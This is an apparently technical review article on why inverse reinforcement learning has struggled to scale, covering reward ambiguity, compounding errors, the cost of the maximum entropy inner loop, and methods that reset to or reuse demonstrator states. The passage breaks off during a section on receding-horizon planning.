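# Why inverse reinforcement learning has struggled to scale to complex rewards and large environments

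## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and what scaling it means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, from the behaviour of someone who already acts well by that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores highly.

IRL is appealing because good behaviour is often easier to show than to specify. Gleave and Toyer (2022) start from the most direct way to automate a task, which is to write out the steps by hand. A reward function saves the engineer from listing the steps, but somebody still has to write it, and the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that engineers often spend a lot of effort adjusting the reward until it produces the behaviour they want. A driver trades speed against following distance,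 lane changes and much else, and few drivers could say how much weight they give each. IRL tries to infer those weights from how they drive. This works well in small problems with simple rewards, but much less reliably in large environments with complex ones.

### The forward problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon, the number of steps in an episode, written T or H. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Much of the theory below sets γ to 1 and relies on the finite horizon instead. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

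Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a driver nearing a difficult merge at a freeway entry ramp. The state could be the positions and speeds of her car and another car, and the actions could be to brake or to hold speed. The transition probabilities describe how the two cars are likely to move. Suppose her reward is −1 for each second she loses and −1,000 for a collision.

A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards when the driver follows π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total if she takes action a first and then follows π. Suppose that in one state, holding speed carries a 1-in-200 risk of a collision, while braking is safe but adds three seconds. Ignoring everything after the merge, Q(hold) = −5 and Q(brake) = −3, so the best policy is to brake and the value of the state is −3.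 Finding a good policy for a given reward is the forward problem.

### The inverse problem

An observer who can't see the reward knows the states, the actions and the risks, sees the driver brake, and wants to know how many seconds, c, the driver would give up to avoid a collision. Braking is better than holding her speed only if c/200 is more than 3, so c must be more than 600. At a second ramp, where the risk is 1 in 400 and the delay is again three seconds, she holds her speed, so c must be less than 1,200. More footage of the same two ramps will not narrow the range further.

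Given demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, IRL generally looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal or close to it. Researchers usually call the demonstrator the "expert", even when its behaviour is imperfect.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists two other names for inverse reinforcement learning: inverse optimal control, for which it cites Kalman's 1964 work, and structural estimation, the economists' term. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. The first handled a table of rewards over finitely many states, the second handled a weighted sum of features over a possibly infinite state space, and the third worked from a finite set of observed trajectories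 instead of the full policy. The paper already identified reward ambiguity, the fact that many rewards explain the same behaviour, as a key issue in all three cases.

### Why learn a reward at all?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to imitate a demonstrator than IRL. It treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as output. It needs no reward and no rollouts (runs of the learner's own policy in the environment). IRL is considerably more complex, partly because it has to solve the forward problem repeatedly, but Swamy and colleagues give three reasons to use it anyway.

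Assuming a form for the reward restricts the policies under consideration. In 10,000 merge situations, each a one-off choice between braking and holding, there are 2^10,000 possible deterministic policies. But if the reward's only unknown parameter is c, each situation has a single threshold value of c at which the driver switches from holding to braking, so at most 10,001 policies are optimal for some value of c. If the assumed form of the reward is right, an IRL method starts with this structure, while a cloning method has to find it in the data.

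Another is transfer, which means using a learned reward in a new environment. A cloned policy is fitted to the old ramp's geometry, whereas the number c should apply at any ramp. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The remaining reason is protection against compounding errors, and here the theory has moved a good deal since 2010.

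### Compounding errors

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because the learner's actions determine which states it visits next. One mistake can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no data and is likely to make another mistake. They derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

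*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the average training error per step is ε, cloning can lose on the order of εT² in total reward over T steps, while IRL with rollouts loses at most on the order of εT. Both rates are tight, meaning that each occurs in some environment.

Their cliff example shows where the difference comes from. A demonstrator walks along a cliff edge for 100 steps. Anyone who steps off stays at the bottom and incurs a loss of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. A cloned policy steps off at the first step with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes. Its error averaged over the 100 demonstrated states is only 0.001, but its expected loss is about 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is εT². If we instead run the policy in the environment and compare where it spends its time with where the demonstrator does, the error is 0.1, because on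 average it spends a tenth of its steps at the bottom of the cliff. With this measure of error, the loss of 10 is εT.

So the same policy with the same loss satisfies both bounds, because ε means something different in each. The linear bound is an advantage because a low training error on rollouts guarantees good performance, while a low cloning error does not. But it doesn't guarantee that IRL will reach that low error from the same demonstrations. The 2023 paper's claim that IRL methods "will not suffer from compounding errors" is also too strong. The 2021 paper itself proves that when mistakes are irrecoverable, an error rate of κ in choosing actions can lead to a loss on the order of κT², even when the learner practises in the environment. To keep the loss linear in such cases, the learner has to make mistakes less often as the horizon grows.

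*Of Moments and Matching* also reports mixed results. In simulated robot control tasks, cloning recovered the optimal policy once it had enough demonstrations. But in HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot, the paper's rollout-based method needed far less data.

### The reply: cloning does better than its bound

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many demonstrations cloning needs, instead of taking ε as given. The classical argument bounds the average error per step, then assumes each error has the worst possible consequences. Foster, Block and Misra instead bound the chance that learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode. In the cliff example that chance is 0.1, and multiplying it by the largest possible loss in an episode, 100, gives the true loss of 10 with no extra factor of T.

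Their cloning method minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. For a deterministic demonstrator and n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, they prove

loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can yield and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss to a tenth of R, whether the episode has 50 steps or 5,000.

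The result holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own. The policy must also share its parameters across time steps, as a single neural network does, because otherwise log|Π| grows with T. The result also changes if the demonstrator's choices involve randomness. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy grows, according to the analysis of Foster and colleagues.

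| Reward | Deterministic demonstrator, shared parameters | Deterministic demonstrator, separate policy for each step | Random demonstrator, shared parameters (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded total per episode | No growth with T | T | No growth with T |
| Up to 1 at every step | T | T² | T² |

The shared-parameter columns matter most in practice, since nearly all empirical work shares parameters. The assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator is harder to justify. For example, a learner that sees only sensor data can't represent a human driver who reacts to things the sensors miss. When the assumption fails, an error term multiplied by the horizon can reappear, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

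Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. On Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the loss hardly changed with the horizon, and on the Atari game BeamRider it fell slightly. It rose on a bracket-completion task for a small language model, which they attributed to the task becoming more complex with length. These experiments gave the learner the same network architecture as the demonstrator, so the representability condition held by construction. Cloning with ordinary squared error did about as well on Walker2d, so the choice of loss function probably mattered little there.

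Continuous actions are a more serious limit. The proof requires the learner to match the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible when choosing among nine joystick moves but not when setting a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator's error exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. The construction uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations, but the controller that steadies one destabilises the other. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no control ended up with smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

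The result also covers IRL if it has no further interaction with the environment. IRL's protection therefore comes from its rollouts, and a learned reward alone does not prevent the blow-up. Simchowitz and colleagues show that cloning can also avoid the blow-up with more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time or draw actions from a diffusion model, or with demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) later accepts the split between benign discrete problems and hard continuous ones and builds on two of these remedies. Walker2d also has continuous actions but showed no blow-up, so the exponential case is possible and worth guarding against but is not the usual outcome.

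Compounding errors are therefore a weaker argument for IRL than they were in 2010, at least where actions are discrete and demonstrations are plentiful. Foster and colleagues still expect IRL with rollouts to need fewer demonstrations than cloning in some situations. The case for IRL now depends more on the other two reasons, structure and transfer.

### Two standards of success

An IRL method can aim to match the demonstrator's performance in the environment where the demonstrations took place, or to recover a reward that is reusable elsewhere. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) explicitly settles for the first. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

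In the merging example, a learner can reproduce the driver's behaviour without recovering her reward. Her behaviour at two ramps implies that c is between 600 and 1,200. One learner estimates c at 700 and another at 1,100, and both reproduce her driving at those ramps perfectly. At a third ramp, the risk of holding speed is 1 in 300 and braking still loses three seconds, so the right choice depends on whether c is above 900. The first learner holds speed and the second brakes. At most one of them matches what she would do, and the original data can't show which.

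A learner can also have exactly the right reward and still drive badly because it cannot solve the forward problem, so failure at imitation does not prove that the reward is wrong. Success at imitation is poor evidence about the reward too.

### What has to scale

An environment can be large in several ways, and a method may handle one but fail on another. The simplest is having many states. If a policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, Foster and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and so does the number of demonstrations needed.

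An environment can also be large because each observation is large. A Walker2d state consists of 17 numbers. A BeamRider frame is an image of 210 by 160 pixels in three colours, or 100,800 numbers, and the learner has to discover which of them matter. A road network has a great many states, but each has a short description.

A longer horizon gives errors more steps in which to compound. It also makes the forward problem harder, because the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every step.

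The reward class is the set of reward functions the algorithm may choose from. In the driver example, the reward had one unknown number. Ng and Russell represented rewards with a table or a set of feature weights, and later methods use neural networks with very many parameters. A richer class can express subtler preferences, but it also includes more wrong rewards that fit the same demonstrations.

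The last aspect of scaling is the variety of environments. This variety doesn't matter for a method that only has to imitate behavior at one ramp, but a reward meant for every ramp in the country has to be right about trade-offs that never came up in the demonstrations.

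## The inner loop: why every change of reward needs a new solution

To judge how well a candidate reward fits the demonstrations, an IRL algorithm has to solve the forward problem, which is to work out how an agent with that reward would behave. In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu describe the classic algorithms as two nested loops. The inner loop solves the forward problem for the current reward, and the outer loop compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward. For high-dimensional continuous systems, they call matching behaviour over the whole state space "a fundamental impediment to scalability".

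Maximum entropy IRL is a good place to see where the two loops come from, because each step is a short calculation.

### From path rewards to path probabilities

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). For a drive across town, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns, and θ holds a weight for each. The feature counts f(τ) of a path τ are the sums of its features along the path, so its total reward is R(τ) = θ · f(τ). If a learner's expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's, it therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

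Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. It maximises −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to the counts matching and the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier (a price on violating a constraint) θ for the counts and μ for the sum, setting the derivative to zero gives

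−log p(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + μ = 0,

and therefore

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. The multipliers on the counts play the role of reward weights. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times less likely. In this form the result applies to deterministic environments, where each action has one certain outcome.

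The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The log-likelihood of one demonstration is θ · f(τ) − log Z. Differentiating the first part with respect to θ gives f(τ). Differentiating log Z gives the average of f over all paths, weighted by their current probabilities. Averaged over the demonstrations, this becomes

gradient = demonstrator's feature counts − expected feature counts under the current θ.

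The first term depends only on the data, so it never changes. The second describes how an agent with the current reward would behave, so it has to be recomputed whenever θ changes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the gradient for a neural network reward has the same two terms, with derivatives of the reward in place of the features, so a more expressive reward class doesn't remove the second term.

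### The soft Bellman recursion

Listing all the paths is hopeless. With 4 actions and 20 steps there are 4²⁰ of them, or about 10¹². But paths share their later parts, so the algorithm can group them by their first action. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(R) over all paths starting from state s, and let V(s) = log Z(s). If action a leads from s to s′, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

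π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The algorithm starts at the last step, where Q is the reward, and works backwards. The recursion is the same as in ordinary planning, except that it replaces the largest Q-value with a "soft" maximum, the log of the summed exponentials of the Q-values. The soft maximum is close to the ordinary one when one action is clearly best. For example, it is 5.13 for Q-values of 5 and 3.

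In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes lead from A to B, each with a total reward of 0. One is separate from the start, and the other two share a first leg before they split. In the soft version, the value at the split is V = log(1 + 1) = 0.69, so the shared leg has a Q-value of 0.69 and the separate route has a Q-value of 0. The policy therefore takes the shared leg with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3, which matches the path formula. A model that scores each action by its single best continuation would give the separate route probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

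Once it has the policy, the algorithm runs forwards from the starting state, step by step, to find how often the policy visits each state. Those frequencies give the expected feature counts.

If actions have random outcomes, the recursion uses the expected value of V(s′). Gleave and Toyer call this version maximum causal entropy IRL. The 2008 method instead multiplied exp(R) by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer warn that it can imply risk-seeking. For the driver at the freeway ramp, with Q-values of −5 for holding her speed and −3 for braking, the causal version predicts that she holds 12% of the time. The 2008 formula gives braking a weight of exp(−3) = 0.05 and holding a weight of about 0.995, because the 1-in-200 crash adds almost nothing to the sum. It therefore predicts that she holds 95% of the time.

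### Two routes, many policies

A driver chooses between a left and a right route and takes the left one on 8 of 10 trips. The algorithm starts with a reward of 0 for each route and uses a step size of 1. Under these rewards the policy takes each route half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the left route and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for the right. Each row of the table needs a new policy.

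| Reward updates so far | Reward, left | Reward, right | Probability of left | Gradient for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.80 | 0 |

It takes seven updates, and so eight policies, to get within 0.01 of the driver's behaviour.

Suppose the algorithm computed the policy once and reused it to save effort. It would keep comparing the driver's 0.8 with the original 0.5, so the gap between the two rewards would grow by 0.6 at every update. After ten updates the gap would be 6, and the policy for those rewards would take the left route 99.8% of the time, but the algorithm would have no way to detect that the reward had overshot.

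This example is small enough to solve without a loop, because the gap must equal log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Such a direct calculation fails once decisions depend on each other. If the reward has a single weight for left turns, changing that weight alters the value of every junction from which the driver might later turn left. The algorithm has to recompute those values to find out how the driver's behaviour changes.

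### Counting the operations

For a table of S states and A actions, each backward sweep computes a Q-value for every state and action, and each Q-value is a sum over up to S possible next states. H sweeps therefore take about S²AH operations, and the forward pass takes about as many again. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 sweeps, one reward update takes about 8 × 10⁸ operations, and 200 updates take about 1.6 × 10¹¹. An ordinary computer can handle this total, which falls by a factor of 1,000 if every action leads to just one next state.

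Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms computed the visit frequencies only approximately, and that exact frequencies improved the learned rewards. Their basic exact algorithm handles demonstrations of different lengths, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. They reduced this to linear growth by adding a dummy state that pads shorter demonstrations to the length of the longest. Each solution then takes less computation, but the algorithm still repeats both passes after every change of the reward.

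The main difficulty is S, the number of states. Road networks are manageable because each junction has few exits, and Ziebart and colleagues handled one with over 300,000 states in 2008. But dividing each of the 17 numbers in a Walker2d state into only ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states. Sweeping through a table that large is impractical even once, let alone after every reward update.

Both passes also require the transition probabilities. These are known for a road map but usually not for a robot walking on gravel, where the algorithm has to replace the sum over next states with rollouts. Even when the policy is already known, estimating how often it reaches a state whose true frequency is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.01, takes 1,600 independent rollouts. Finding a good policy takes more, because the learner has to try actions with unknown consequences. When the reward changes, the learner's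 transition data stays valid, but its values and policy are out of date.

*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Expert-Learner Zero-Sum Games* (2023) compares its own algorithm with a two-loop method on a small control problem. The two-loop method needed 587 outer updates, 2,783 inner updates and 21,242 groups of data, and took about 170 seconds. The paper's algorithm needed 51 updates and 510 groups of data, and took about 4 seconds. The inner loop accounts for most of the two-loop method's updates but can't explain the whole difference, since the 587 outer updates alone are more than ten times 51.

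### Imitation as a game

Swamy and colleagues turned the complaint about the inner loop into a theorem in their 2023 paper. They start by treating IRL as a game between a policy player and a reward player. The reward player picks a reward f that makes the demonstrator look as much better than the learner as possible, and the policy player tries to shrink that difference:

min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

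Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy and J(π, f) is the expected total reward of π under f. If the reward player can choose the true reward, the maximum is at least the learner's shortfall under that reward. So a policy that makes the maximum small performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, even though nobody knows the true reward.

In the two-route example, suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the learner takes each route half the time. The reward player's best choice is 1 for left and −1 for right. The driver then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and the learner scores 0, a difference of 0.6. If the learner also goes left 80% of the time, the two have the same average score under every reward.

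If each player simply made its best reply to the other's last move, the two could cycle forever without getting there. The policy player would switch to always going left. The reward player would then favour the right route, which the driver takes more often than the learner does, and the policy player would switch to always going right. To prevent this, one player uses a no-regret rule, under which its average result over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight.

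In a dual algorithm, the reward player changes the reward gradually, and the policy player finds the best policy for the current reward. Maximum entropy IRL, for example, takes a small gradient step on the reward weights and then solves the soft Bellman recursion completely. In a primal algorithm, the policy player makes the gradual changes. It can do this by finding the best policy for the average of all the rewards so far, while the reward player picks the reward that most favors the expert over the latest policy. Some adversarial imitation methods are primal. Whether it uses the latest reward or the average, the policy player must solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

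Finally, reinforcement learning can itself be extremely hard. Swamy and colleagues adapted a construction from Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003). The environment is a tree with |A| branches at every node and a depth of T steps. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the demonstrator always takes the leftmost branch. A learner searching by trial and error gets no feedback until it reaches the rewarded leaf. They conclude that in the worst case both kinds of algorithm need on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment to come within half the best possible reward. With 4 actions and 20 steps, that is about 10¹² interactions, which would take 35 years at a thousand per second.

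Behavioural cloning solves the same tree with one demonstration. The 20 recorded decisions show which branch to take at every node on the path, and because the environment is deterministic, a learner that copies them never leaves that path. Swamy and colleagues object that standard IRL turns imitation, a fairly easy problem, into repeatedly solving a much harder one.

### How much the worst case proves

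The tree has a separate leaf for every sequence of actions, so its number of states also grows like |A|^T. This growth in states, not the long horizon alone, causes the explosion. Dann and Brunskill proved in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that with S states in a table, A actions and a horizon of H steps, on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes are enough to learn a policy to accuracy ε, ignoring logarithmic terms. Doubling the horizon from 20 steps to 40 multiplies that figure by four if the number of states stays fixed, but in the tree it multiplies the number of leaves by about 10¹².

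This is only partly reassuring, since many important environments have enormous numbers of states. But most of them also have structure that the tree lacks. In the tree, a near miss earns the same reward as a path that went wrong at the first step. A walking robot whose reward rises with its forward speed gets some feedback at every step. Similar postures also call for similar actions, so what the robot learns in one posture carries over to others.

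The bound also depends on the learner having no map of the environment. An IRL algorithm sets the current reward itself, so the leaf with reward 1 is already identified. With a map of the tree, the algorithm could trace the route from that leaf back to the root in 20 steps. Swamy and colleagues accept that fast planners can make the inner loop efficient for some problems, but they are concerned with problems where the learner has to rely on sampling.

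Even in an unknown environment, a new reward does not necessarily require new exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that first collects trajectories without any reward, so that it can use the same data for rewards it receives later. An IRL algorithm built this way would still need to compute a new policy after each reward update, but it could explore just once. In the tree, that exploration would still take about 10¹² interactions.

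The claim that each round requires a full solution is also too strong, as Swamy and colleagues themselves show. The policy player only has to do as well as the demonstrator under the current reward, not find the best policy for it. If it does so to within ε in every round, its average shortfall under the rewards chosen is at most ε. Because the reward player follows a no-regret rule, no other single reward would have given a much larger average shortfall. Matching the demonstrator could be much easier than finding the best policy, which for some intermediate rewards may be very different from anything the demonstrator did. Swamy and colleagues' faster algorithms take advantage of this weaker requirement by starting rollouts from states in the demonstrations.

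### A few policy steps at a time

Many algorithms don't finish the inner loop. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses two-timescale gradient updates that move the policy faster than the reward. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) alternates a single policy improvement step with one gradient step on the reward.

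The two-route example shows why this can work. Suppose that after each reward update the policy moves only halfway towards the solution, measured by the gap between the Q-values of the two routes. The probability of choosing left goes from 0.50 to 0.57, 0.66, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80, overshoots to 0.81, and then settles at 0.80. The algorithm ends up with the right reward without solving the forward problem exactly after any update.

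The drawback is that the reward overshoots while the policy lags behind. The algorithm keeps raising the reward for the left route because the policy hasn't yet responded to earlier increases. With half steps, the gap between the rewards peaks at 1.52, against a correct value of 1.39. With tenth steps, it peaks at about 3.05, more than twice the correct value, before falling. This is a reason to let the policy move faster than the reward. Stopping early can also leave a policy that looks right alongside a reward that is badly wrong. In the run with tenth steps, the policy takes the left route 79% of the time just as the reward gap peaks.

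The 2022 paper is the best evidence that IRL doesn't need a complete solution for every reward. It proves that its single-loop algorithm converges at a guaranteed rate to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the reward is linear in its features, this point is the maximum entropy solution. For a neural network reward the guarantee is weaker, because a stationary point may not be the best fit. The paper also reports better results than other IRL and imitation methods on simulated robot control tasks, including tests of transfer.

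The alternation between reward and policy updates has proved harder to remove. Linear systems are simple enough that *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) can replace the repeated updates with a regression step followed by one convex optimisation problem. Elsewhere, most methods still alternate, according to *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), because they generally can't extract a training signal for the reward directly from demonstrations. Demonstrations record actions without scores, so the algorithm has to learn the reward by comparing the demonstrator's behaviour with that of its own policy.

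Taking small steps avoids solving the forward problem from scratch each time, but the policy still has to become good by the end of training. Small steps don't help if exploration is the bottleneck, as in the tree, because the learner gets no signal for improving its policy until a rollout reaches the rewarded leaf.

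## Ways to make the inner loop cheaper, and what each gives up

Demonstrations show which states a good policy visits most often. The classic algorithms use this information to adjust the reward but not to search for a policy, so the learner can spend most of its rollouts far from the states the demonstrator visited. Several methods reduce this computation, but each has a drawback, such as requiring a simulator that can start in any state or learning a reward that works in only one environment.

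### Starting from the demonstrator's states

In 2023, Swamy and colleagues introduced algorithms that start rollouts from states in the demonstrations. They compare this to knowing a few waypoints on the shortest path through a maze, which makes it much quicker to find the way out.

If the tree from the exponential lower bound has 4 actions and 20 steps, and the current reward is at the end of the demonstrator's path, a learner that starts at the demonstrator's last decision finds the reward within four tries. It then starts one decision earlier and tries each of the four actions, following each with the choice it has already learned. Working back to the root this way takes 80 rollouts, compared with about 10¹² if the learner always starts at the root. If the current reward is at some other leaf, the learner will probably miss it, but the demonstrator misses it too, and the learner only has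 to do as well as the demonstrator.

Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) learns a policy for each step, working backwards from the last. At each step, it draws a state that the demonstrator visited at that step, takes a random action, and then follows the policies it has already learned for the later steps. It uses this data to choose a policy that keeps the difference between learner and demonstrator small under every candidate reward. Each of the T stages needs at most on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the bound per stage by eight.

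MMDP produces a separate policy for every step, which is unwieldy when an episode has 1,000 steps. No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) learns a single policy instead. It picks a step at random, starts from a state the demonstrator visited at that step, takes one random action and follows its previous policy to the end of the episode. Each update uses the data from all earlier rounds, which stops the policy from swinging between extremes. A round has the same polynomial bound as a stage of MMDP, but the number of rounds depends on the problem.

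Both algorithms can lose on the order of εT² in total reward, which is no better than the worst case for behavioral cloning. They train on states the demonstrator visited, so a policy that strays from those states early in an episode may have had little training in the states it reaches next.

These methods still have an advantage over cloning when mistakes are avoidable. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, an environment has three rows, and the learner earns a reward for each step in the top two. The demonstrator always stays in the middle row. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down a row with probability 0.1. Cloning copies the demonstrator's first action and stays in the middle, so it has a 10% chance of spending the other 99 steps in the bottom row, an average loss of 9.9. MMDP chooses its first action by testing it with the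 later policies. It moves up first and loses nothing, because a slip from the top row only leads to the middle one.

The third algorithm, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of start. With probability α it starts from a demonstrator's state, and otherwise it does an ordinary rollout. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives standard IRL. Its loss is at most

min(εT², ε_RL·T),

where ε is the average training error on the demonstrator's states and ε_RL is the average error on rollouts from the ordinary start. With 100 steps, ε = 0.001 and ε_RL = 0.02, the two terms are 10 and 2, so the loss is at most 2. However, the bound takes both errors as given. It doesn't tell us how many rollouts a half-and-half mixture needs to make either of them small, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to prove more.

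They tested FILTER on simulated locomotion tasks and on antmaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Each learner received 25 demonstrations, and the results cover 10 runs. Cloning already matches the demonstrator on the locomotion tasks with that much data, so they made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. They did not add this noise to the demonstrations or to antmaze. In four of the five environments, FILTER beat cloning and found strong policies much faster than a strengthened adversarial imitation method.

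The advantage over cloning on the locomotion tasks therefore depends on noise that the experimenters added. The advantage over standard IRL is more relevant to the inner loop, and the locomotion results are cleaner evidence for it than the antmaze results. Some of the same researchers disclosed in a later paper that the strongest antmaze results also relied on mixing demonstrations into the training data, and FILTER scored zero in that paper's antmaze runs.

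In practice, this approach requires a simulator that can start from any state. This is easy in most simulated environments, but nobody can place a real walking robot in mid-stride with every joint moving at the right speed.

### Mixing demonstrations into the learner's data

A learner can also benefit from the demonstrator's states without starting from them. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) train the policy on a mixture of its own transitions and the demonstrator's, scoring both with the current reward. In the tree, the demonstrator's path is in the training data from the first update, so the Q-function can learn that the leftmost branch is valuable before the learner has reached the leaf.

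In their proof, the policy player has to match the demonstrator only on average over the rounds, not in every round as in the 2023 proofs. Any reinforcement learning method that does this can serve as the inner loop.

Their model-free algorithm, HyPE, needs no special starting states. With M inner steps per round, the policy search contributes a loss on the order of H²/√M, so M must be on the order of H² to keep that loss proportional to the horizon H. The guarantee holds only under strong conditions on the environment, which must have a certain low-complexity structure, and on the class of Q-functions, which must be closed under Bellman updates (updating any function in the class gives another function in the class). Both conditions are hard to check for a neural network controlling a robot.

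The other algorithm, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment from the mixed data. It then searches for a policy inside the model, where it can start from any state, and uses the real environment only to evaluate the result. This removes the need for a special simulator, but the loss bound now includes the square root of the model error, multiplied by H².

On locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations and added noise, HyPE and HyPER reached the demonstrator's level with fewer interactions than FILTER, IQ-Learn (described below) and standard IRL, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. HyPER ran for only 150,000 environment steps, while the others ran for a million. On Antmaze, HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning. It overtook cloning only when Ren and colleagues also let it start from the demonstrator's states in the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without these resets,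 and reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE needed with them.

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, use demonstrations in two ways. The first, expert replay, adds the demonstrator's transitions to the learner's memory. The second, expert Q bootstrapping, uses the demonstrator's next action to estimate the value of the next state.

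The second part helps because a learner normally estimates that value from the action its own policy would take. Suppose the Q-function values the demonstrator's next action at 5, but the current policy would still choose an action valued at 3. The usual estimate is about 3, so the Q-function undervalues the state and gives the policy a weaker signal. Expert Q bootstrapping instead takes the soft maximum of the two values, which is 5.13. The table shows how many iterations a maximum entropy IRL method needed to reach 70% of the demonstrator's performance, averaged over five runs.

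| Task | Original method | With expert replay | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, most of the gain came from the second change. The gain ranged from a factor of about 2 on HalfCheetah to 18 on Hopper.

The mixture must also include the learner's own transitions. When Wu and Choudhury trained on demonstrations alone, performance fell, probably because no data was left to push down inflated values outside the demonstrations. Shares of 25%, 50% and 75% demonstrations all worked about equally well. Wu and Choudhury also added both changes to a different IRL method on Walker2d, where the policy improved on that method's training objective but didn't walk any better.

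This family of methods needs demonstrations that record actions, whereas FILTER needs only states, as Ren and colleagues point out. The experiments mostly measure how quickly the policy improves, so they give little evidence about whether the learned reward would be useful in another environment.

### Planning only a short way ahead

The inner loop is also cheaper if the planner doesn't look all the way to the end of the task. Engineers have long controlled machines by receding-horizon control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from wherever it ends up. Xu and colleagues built their IRL algorithm for continuous control on this. (A version of the idea for road networks, RHIP, is behind the route-finding work at Google Maps.)

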